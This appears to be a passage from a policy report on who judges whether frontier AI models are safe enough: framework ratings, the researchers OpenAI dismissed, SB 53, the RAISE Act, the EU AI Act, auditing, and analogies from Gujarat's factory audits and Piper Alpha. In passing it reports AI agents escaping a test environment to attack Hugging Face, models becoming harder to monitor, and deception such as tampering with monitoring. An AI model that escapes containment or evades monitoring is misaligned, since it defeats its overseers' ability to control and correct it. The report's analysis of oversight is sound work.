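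### Have ratings changed any frameworks?

Raters hope companies will improve to get a better score. SaferAI cites research showing that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. It is less clear whether companies have responded to ratings of their safety frameworks.

SaferAI published a round of ratings in July 2025, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Within ten weeks, xAI and Google DeepMind had revised their frameworks, and both lost points on several criteria. xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places. Google DeepMind replaced the names of its three councils with "appropriate governance function". The evidence sheet that the Future of Life Institute prepared for its December panel still listed the councils, with a note that they came from the older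 version.

Meta's grade from FLI has improved, partly because Meta published a more detailed framework. But FLI notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. Those deadlines may explain Meta's update better than pressure from the ratings does.

OpenAI's case is also ambiguous. In November it introduced a review before staff start using a new model, which is close to what FLI had recommended in July. The Hugging Face attack, which happened in between, probably gave OpenAI a much stronger reason to act than the recommendation did.

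Companies have contributed to the ratings mainly by answering FLI's survey, but an argument by Holden Karnofsky applies to how the frameworks are scored. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that he had pushed for about a year to move Anthropic away from "hard commitments". He thinks rigid promises can distort how a company judges risk. If he is right, a rating that gives more points for "we will" than for "we may" could encourage companies to make promises that lead to worse decisions.

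SaferAI accepts that flexibility may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but it gives firm promises more credit because outsiders can check them. It also gives some credit for outside audits, which could hold a company to account without firm public promises.

This reply is reasonable, but SaferAI's weights don't fit it well. One criterion is whether a company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. All twelve companies scored zero on it, and making the promise in full would add less than 0.2 percentage points to a company's score.

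## What have employees and former employees said?

Outsiders who rate a framework can check whether a company promised to test a model, but the company's employees know whether anyone tested it properly. In the invented trial, an employee could reveal that the novices had the model for only an afternoon, or that a manager cut the trial short to meet a launch date. The company could leave both facts out of its published safety case.

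In September and October 2026, five people left Anthropic or OpenAI amid public disputes about safety. Two resigned, and OpenAI dismissed the other three. They mostly complained about competitive pressure, culture and the treatment of staff, and said much less about whether their employer had wrongly judged a particular model to be safe.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry after three years because neither company was "acting responsibly". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He argued that his colleagues could see the danger but carried on because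 they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

The best-known reply from inside Anthropic mostly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed that people there really believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

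A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year. That is roughly fifty times the rate the British safety regulator would call intolerable for an industrial accident that kills 50 people, and Hubinger was talking about the death of everyone. His figure is a personal guess about future models from all developers, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's "low" rating for its current models. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he also considers current models low-risk.

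The exchange shows that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic shares much of Coxon's fear, but not that Anthropic misjudged any particular model.

### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October, and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. On 8 October the three published an open letter, and each described the dismissal on social media.

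| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared the company's intellectual property |
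| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |

Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". All three denied leaking information for a September article in The Information about a supposed new design that would make models harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree to limits on such designs.

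OpenAI replied that it had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agrees with the letter's recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

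Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons for the firings. It may have been protecting the employees' privacy or preparing for a lawsuit. But privacy wouldn't stop it from explaining the reasons to the researchers, and Balesni publicly invited it to do so. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements whether OpenAI punished misconduct, retaliated against inconvenient employees, or did some of both.

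### What the open letter asked for

The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. The letter gave the directors an account of the dismissals that didn't come from management.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, to reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

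Their warning about monitoring is easy to check because OpenAI had itself reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and Korbak had worked on finding out why. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors in November, though with narrower access than Altman had promised.

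The effect on the remaining staff is harder to measure. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may avoid anything that looks similar, including conversations that the rules allow. An outside assessor might then find that the people it interviews are allowed to speak but prefer not to risk it. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules, without discussing the three cases.

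Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). If they meant the pause that began in September, it had ended about a month before their request, as OpenAI's staff would have known.

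### The author of OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson is probably the most relevant witness, because he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks the problem is the culture, not a missing rule. He wants the leading companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants.

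He criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

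OpenAI's approach has a reasonable defence. Millions of users find problems that no test would, and engineers in other industries have learned a great deal from accidents. But the approach works only while failures are small enough to recover from. If every launch had a 2% chance of a serious failure, a company would have a better than one in five chance of at least one over 12 launches. That risk might be acceptable if a failure means an embarrassing chatbot, but not if it means a pandemic.

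Robinson's criticism is mostly about OpenAI's general approach, so it doesn't show that any of the 12 reports was false. A report can be accurate and still describe tests that the staff wanted more time to run. His experience makes him a good judge of whether the staff had enough time, though former colleagues might disagree with him.

California's attorney general has made a similar charge in court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, blames OpenAI's internal culture for the Hugging Face attack and alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. These are allegations that OpenAI can contest, but the court can order it to hand over documents and make witnesses testify under oath, so the case could settle questions that an essay can't.

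### Earlier warnings from OpenAI staff

Former OpenAI employees were criticising the company's safety work well before 2026. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. *OpenAI Exodus*, a blog post from that month, recounts his claim that the company starved the team of resources and broke a public promise to give it computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise. The company's records would show how much the team received, so the claim about computing power is much easier to test than a complaint about culture.

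Two other former employees have argued more directly that a company shouldn't be trusted to assess itself. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there. He later founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, so he now has a professional interest in that conclusion. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI, argued in The New York Times in October 2025 that people deserve more than a company's word that it has fixed a safety problem. Both arguments apply even if nobody is lying, because an honest employee can still be biased and an honest company can still benefit from proving that it did what it said.

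Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in 2024, describes a pattern at several technology companies. A company sets up a safety or ethics team and supports it at first. Executives then lose enthusiasm, commercial incentives take over and the team loses resources. Some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team, saying that its work is now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI's Preparedness team may be a recent example, though OpenAI denies disbanding it.

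### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On the day the open letter appeared, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier AI companies. There is a good case for leaving, because safety researchers make a company's models more useful as well as safer, and their presence can reassure customers and politicians about a company that hasn't earned their trust. A company that lost many safety researchers at once might also have to change its behaviour to keep the rest.

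The argument for staying is that somebody has to check the company's work. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, an employee writes a dissent report before a large training run. If the most worried employees all resign, a less worried one will write it. Korbak and colleagues call researchers inside OpenAI a "frontline defense" and, even after being dismissed, urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission.

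An employee deciding whether to resign, like a company deciding whether to pause, can reason that someone less careful would take their place, so stopping would achieve little. That argument may hold for one researcher, but it is weaker for two hundred who leave together. The case for staying is strongest for people who can change a decision, such as a head of safety with a veto, and weaker for those whose objections the company records and then ignores.

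### Where an employee can take a concern

Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to protect staff from retaliation if they use its anonymous reporting channel. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. If an agreement contains such a clause, the employee must be free to disclose that it exists. Otherwise, outsiders can't know whether a former employee is silent by choice.

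Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a possible violation through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to investigate. But until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. In the "right to warn" letter of June 2024, current and former staff of leading AI companies asked for a way to act if a company was endangering the public. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, discusses the letter alongside the dispute over OpenAI's agreements.

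California's SB 53 put some of these protections into law. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for reporting either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident;
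- a violation of the law itself, which includes breaking the developer's own published framework.

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then meet a higher standard, with clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the employee every month, and normally pass the reports to their officers and directors every quarter.

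The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate. METR and journalists aren't on that list, so the law would probably not protect a researcher fired for telling METR too much, even if the company had invited METR to work there. The law might not cover Robinson's complaint either, because a launch schedule that leaves too little room for care isn't necessarily a specific danger or a violation.

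### How much does the testimony show?

Employees who speak out are not a random sample. Suppose two companies each have 2,000 staff. At the careful one, 2% think the company is reckless, and one in 20 of those says so publicly. At the reckless one, 30% think so, but only one in 200 of those says so publicly, because the others are afraid or have valuable shares to lose. The careful company would have two public critics and the reckless one three, so we could learn almost nothing about which was which by counting them.

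More than a thousand people at leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed the July open letter calling for slower AI development, so the concern isn't limited to people who resign or lose their jobs. The letter is a better guide than those departures to what the wider staff think, but someone can want the whole industry to slow down and still think their own company judged its latest model correctly.

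Confidentiality makes vague warnings hard to interpret. A former employee who talks only about "culture" may have no better evidence, or may have seen an alarming test result that a contract forbids them to describe. Current employees can see the latest evidence, but they own shares that would lose value if they made it public. Hubinger's statement is more credible because it was hardly in his financial interest.

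The most useful claims are ones that somebody could check against a record.

| Claim | What would settle it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon: the companies are gambling with people's lives | No single record; it depends on how much risk is acceptable | Anthropic's head of alignment science shares much of his fear |
| The three researchers: OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them were pretexts | The investigation's findings and the policies in force at the time | OpenAI says they broke its rules but has published no details |
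| The three researchers: frontier models are becoming harder to monitor | Repeated tests on successive models | OpenAI reported this about Astra |
| Robinson: launches leave too little room for care | Launch schedules, and tests that staff cut short or dropped | OpenAI says it keeps improving its safety measures |
| Two OpenAI employees, in The New York Times: executives dismissed warnings about weak security | Messages from before the attack | The models later escaped |

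The security warning is the most specific of these claims and the most relevant to a safety judgement. If the messages exist, they would show what the executives knew and when. An employee may not be free to publish them, but an outside assessor with access to staff and company records could check what staff say against the records.

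## Does any law let someone else overrule the developer?

An assessor or employee who finds a serious flaw in a safety case can tell the board or the public, but outside the company only a government can force a developer to act on it. California and New York can penalise a developer under state law for breaking its own framework, but a developer doesn't need either state's approval to release a model. The European Union can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, though it lets the developer judge the model first.

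| Law or agreement | Who sets the acceptance criterion | Who judges the safety case | What the authorities can do if they disagree | Maximum penalty for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Sue if the developer broke its framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | Penalise a broken framework; write further rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
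| EU AI Act | Developer, which must justify it | Developer first, then the EU's AI Office if it chooses | Demand safeguards, or restrict or recall the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not covered | An auditor, if the developer hires one | Discipline the auditor | None |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer, with an auditor checking its controls | Nothing | None |

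### California can punish a broken promise

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, implement, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must cover subjects such as capability thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, but the developer decides what to promise about each.

Suppose two companies each test a chat model by giving novices access to it for one afternoon, then release it on that evidence. Company A's framework promised a second trial with better tools before any release, but A skipped it. Company B's framework promised "appropriate testing", and B decided that one afternoon was appropriate. The state could penalise A, which could have avoided this by promising less, but it would struggle to show that B had broken any promise.

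A developer also doesn't need anyone's permission to weaken a promise it has already made. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, which should make it harder to weaken a framework as quietly as some companies in Zhu's study did.

SB 53 takes away some of the developer's power to interpret its own rules. If the attorney general sued over a dispute like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, a judge would decide what the framework meant. A developer that fails to report a critical safety incident also faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

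The final amendments weakened the bill. An analysis for the California Legislature lists them, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. Even $10 million would have been only 0.5% of the value of the hypothetical $2 billion release, so a developer probably has more to fear from the publicity of a lawsuit than from the penalty.

Another late change matters more for safety cases. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements, but legislators exempted those a company made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Punishing every honest mistake about such a new technology would be harsh, but the exemption probably also protects a company that sincerely underestimated a risk because it wanted to release the model, as long as its reasoning seemed reasonable at the time.

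Legislators also let developers keep their risk assessments of internal models private. The companies send confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services instead. The legislature removed a requirement for independent safety audits, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

The state can sometimes seek more than financial penalties. The attorney general's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack also asks for an injunction, so a judge could order OpenAI to change its practices, though the suit came four months after the attack.

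### New York drops its own standard

New York nearly adopted an acceptance criterion written by legislators instead of developers. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have found a model too dangerous even if the developer had followed its own framework.

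Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, did not include the ban.

Her objection had some merit, because a developer could not have known in advance how much risk a judge would call unreasonable. But judges already decide what is reasonable when somebody sues a carmaker or a surgeon. And the amendments left the standard to the developers, whose own wording is just as vague.

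The final text kept the safety plan requirement, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* calls the core of the law. The required frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the two states define catastrophic risk the same way. A developer that complies with California's law should therefore have little trouble with this part of New York's.

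New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it and can write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The attorney general can also enforce some of the duties, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The penalties are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

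The office's power to write rules is the biggest difference from California, though it is unclear how far that power extends. An agency can normally only fill in the details of the law it administers, and this law is about publishing a framework and following it. The office could perhaps require developers to explain their acceptance criteria more fully, but it probably couldn't choose a criterion for them.

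### Europe can reject the developer's judgement

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", whether or not they have promised to. These risks include large-scale harm to public health and safety. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories get more legal certainty and less paperwork than companies that prove compliance in some other way.

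The Code's rules on catastrophic risk, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, follow the familiar routine:

1. The provider writes a framework with its own acceptance criteria and risk tiers, which are levels of risk that call for particular safeguards. It has to justify both.
2. Before it puts a model on the market, it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they aren't.
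3. It reports what it did to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

The developer still sets the criterion and makes the first decision, but its framework must be "state-of-the-art", and it must record how and why it changes each version. Company B would have to justify its view that one afternoon was enough, and the AI Office could reject that justification. A developer could therefore break European law, at least in principle, by making a weak promise, while California can act only if the developer fails to keep its promise.

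The Code also requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models in addition to their own staff, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can skip the outside evaluators in two cases: if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it can't appoint anybody suitably qualified.

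The first exemption makes sense for a small update, but a developer should find it hard to use for a model much more capable than any before it. The second may matter more in practice, because few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, mostly through the AI Office. Under the Act it can:

- demand documents and information from the developer;
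- test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code;
- require safeguards if its tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
- require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls these last two measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

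For the invented chat model, the AI Office could get the full records of the trial and see that the novices had only one afternoon. It could then give a more patient tester better tools. If that tester got expert help with a pathogen, the office could overrule the company and require a filter, and could take the model off the European market if the company refused.

The fines are also large enough to affect a decision. A company with worldwide revenue of $40 billion could face a fine of $1.2 billion, or 60% of what the invented release was worth. The same company would have to commit 1,200 violations in California to owe that much.

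The AI Office has weaknesses, however. The Code doesn't require the office's approval before a release, so the public may be using a dangerous model while the office gathers evidence. The office also needs experts who could earn far more at the companies it regulates. In July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, which should help.

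A recall also applies only in the EU. A terrorist elsewhere could still use the model to make a biological weapon, and the resulting pandemic could reach Europe. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only in its American offices. But a model can do harm before any customer uses it. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment.

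### California decides who may audit

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that deal with auditors instead of developers. Early drafts of one of them, SB 813, were much closer to independent adjudication. At first, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and an organisation could have withdrawn its certificate from a model that no longer met its requirements. A certificate would have given the developer some protection against lawsuits over harm the model caused.

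A developer that wanted this protection would have had to let somebody else set the standard and judge the model. But if developers could choose between several certifiers, the most lenient one would have attracted the most business, and the developers it certified would have been harder to sue. So the public may not have lost much when legislators dropped the idea.

The final version of SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations must show that they can assess the risks of an AI model. They may charge the developer market rates, but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The bill doesn't require developers to hire one. If someone sues a developer that has hired one, the audit counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case.

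Legislators also changed the bill's definition of an audit. In an earlier version, the auditor would have checked whether a model met minimum requirements for safety or security. Now the auditor checks the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor of the chat model could therefore check whether the company has a procedure for running trials and followed it, without asking whether one afternoon of trials was enough.

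The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029 nobody may sell these audits in California without registering with the state, and auditors may not have a financial or business interest that would impair their judgement. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company they had audited for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration, but the law has no penalty for a developer that ignores an auditor's findings.

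These rules could still be useful because Illinois requires an annual audit under SB 315, other states may follow, and someone has to decide who is qualified to do the audits. Independence is also expensive. The Next Web reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of AI computing, which OpenAI provided for free. An auditor might do less testing if it had to pay for the computing itself, but if it relies on the developer to pay, it needs protection in case the developer dislikes the result.

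OpenAI announced its support for both bills on the day the governor signed them. OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and that public standards and independent verification should replace this system. He would prefer Congress to require the assessments, and he acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it was now supporting. The endorsement came too late to strengthen the two bills, which the legislature had already passed, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to oppose compulsory assessments later.

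### The White House accord binds nobody

Congress has not passed such a requirement. What exists nationally is a two-page accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
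2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This would be a sensible way to check whether a company's filters are on, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model with working filters is safe enough, because the accord has no acceptance criterion and the auditor can't block a release.

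Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force Trump set up soon afterwards has no statutory authority either. But the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

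Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Each also promised to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

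The order of these deadlines is odd, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has standards to be audited against. The auditor might use that month to argue for better standards, but the company will still write them. The dates at least let outsiders see whether the companies keep this part of their promise.

### Which powers has the developer lost?

The American measures take away very little of the six powers involved in calling a model safe enough. Under SB 813, AB 1405 and the accord, a developer can keep all six if it wants to. The table compares the laws that do apply to developers.

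| Power | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the acceptance criterion | Developer keeps it | Developer keeps it, but must justify it to a regulator that can object |
| Producing the evidence | Developer keeps it | Shared with outside evaluators and, if it chooses, the AI Office |
| Writing the argument | Developer keeps it | Developer keeps it |
| Judging the argument | Developer keeps it | Developer judges first, but the AI Office can overrule it |
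| Interpreting disputed wording | A court can overrule the developer if the state sues | The AI Office and the courts can overrule the developer |
| Changing the rule | Developer keeps it, but must publish and explain the change | Developer keeps it, but must record and explain the change |

The developer can reasonably keep writing the safety argument, because it knows the model best. Its control over the rule is harder to defend, because a developer that loses a dispute in California over the wording of its framework can pay the penalty, change that wording and release its next model under the new version.

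## What would an independent adjudicator change?

An independent adjudicator could stop a developer from releasing a model, or from training it further, until the developer showed that the risk was below a limit somebody else set. No American AI law provides for this, and in Europe the developer still judges first. Other industries have let outsiders judge safety for decades, with mixed results.

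### Gujarat's factories

The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years on 473 plants. About half the plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

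1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool, which was enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
3. They sent independent technicians, unannounced, to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' visits.
4. In the second year, they linked the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the limit on particulates, but the ordinary audits cited only 7% of plants for it. Auditors often charged less than the measurements would have cost, so they probably skipped some.

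Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. The plants then cut emissions by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

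The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The unannounced rechecks may have mattered as much as the method of payment. But the old system already had safeguards like those in California's new law on AI auditors, and they weren't enough while the factories chose and paid the auditors. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike them off for inaccurate reports.

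The researchers also roughly doubled the number of government inspections at some plants, from two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) reports, in a preliminary analysis, that inspected plants received more citations but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps between an inspection and a penalty. The audits may have worked better because the plants expected them to give reliable readings to the regulator, which could close the plants. An AI assessor's findings may likewise have little effect unless they reach somebody who can act on them.

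*Outsider Oversight* (2022) applies the result to AI and concludes that a company should ideally neither choose nor pay its auditor. That seems right, though AI auditors have a harder job. A factory auditor measures the amount of a pollutant and compares it with a legal limit. AI auditors have no agreed way to measure the risk of a pandemic and no set limit to compare it with.

### Piper Alpha, the 737 MAX and the Nimrod

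In July 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, Britain gave its offshore regulator a veto by making it illegal to operate a platform unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

Under the current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator of a new production platform normally sends its safety case to the regulator at least six months before starting work. The operator has to show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and taken suitable measures. The platform can't operate until the regulator accepts the case.

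The operator must review the case at least every five years, and the regulator must also accept any material change before it takes effect. The regulator can demand revisions, and if it rejects the operator's response, it can suspend the case, which means the operator must stop work. An AI developer under such rules couldn't respond to an unfavourable ruling by quietly rewriting its framework.

These rules show that a regulator can run a system of vetoes, but not that the vetoes save lives. The researchers in Gujarat randomly assigned factories to two systems, but nobody did the same with oil platforms.

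American aircraft makers also need a regulator's approval, but that approval did not prevent two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found several cases in which these employees failed to alert the FAA to possible safety problems. One of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault, although federal guidelines assumed four seconds. Boeing had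 no legal duty to share the result.

FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which Democratic staff wrote, blames regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The FAA had a veto, but it got some of its information and judgement from people whose employer wanted the aircraft approved.

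An adviser from outside the manufacturer can fail too. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and held QinetiQ partly responsible.

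A careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss, according to Parallel Project Training's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE had left some hazards unresolved and misled the ministry's team and QinetiQ about this when it handed over its work. An adviser who had checked the list of hazards might have noticed the gaps. Haddon-Cave (2009), the barrister who led the review, said in a statement that the ministry had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority.

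### Four designs for AI

In the simplest design, outside reviewers publish comments on a company's safety argument, as METR already does for some of Anthropic's risk reports. Their criticism can persuade the company to correct its argument or even change its training, but the company keeps all six powers.

A second design is an audit opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. It describes four levels of assurance and recommends the first for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to do such work.

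| Level | Typical length | Basis for the opinion | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, and the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Mostly direct evidence, including interviews and checks on the safety case | Long-running concealment; problems in areas the auditors didn't sample | $1 million or more |
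| 3 | Several years | Full access to models, and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
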